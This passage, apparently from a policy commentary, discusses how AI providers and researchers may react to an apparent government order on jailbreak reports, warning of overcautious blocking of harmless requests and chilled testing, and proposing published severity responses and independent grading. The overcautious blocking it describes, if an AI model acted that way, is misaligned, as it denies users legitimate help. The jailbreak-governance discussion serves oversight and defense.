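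Providers may draw a less helpful lesson from June and become too restrictive. One person familiar with the order described it to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House. A provider that fears losing its model within a day has good reason to block anything that resembles a reported technique, even if it is harmless, and to discourage testing that might lead to another report. Researchers may also hesitate to report a small flaw if the report could cut off a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

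A provider could reduce both pressures by publishing in advance what it will do at each level of severity. Anthropic has done this only for the worst jailbreaks, promising to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also creating a team to monitor its main channels for reports around the clock. But a provider that grades a jailbreak in its own product always has a reason to call it minor, so disputed grades should go to someone who can repeat the test and has no stake in the model.
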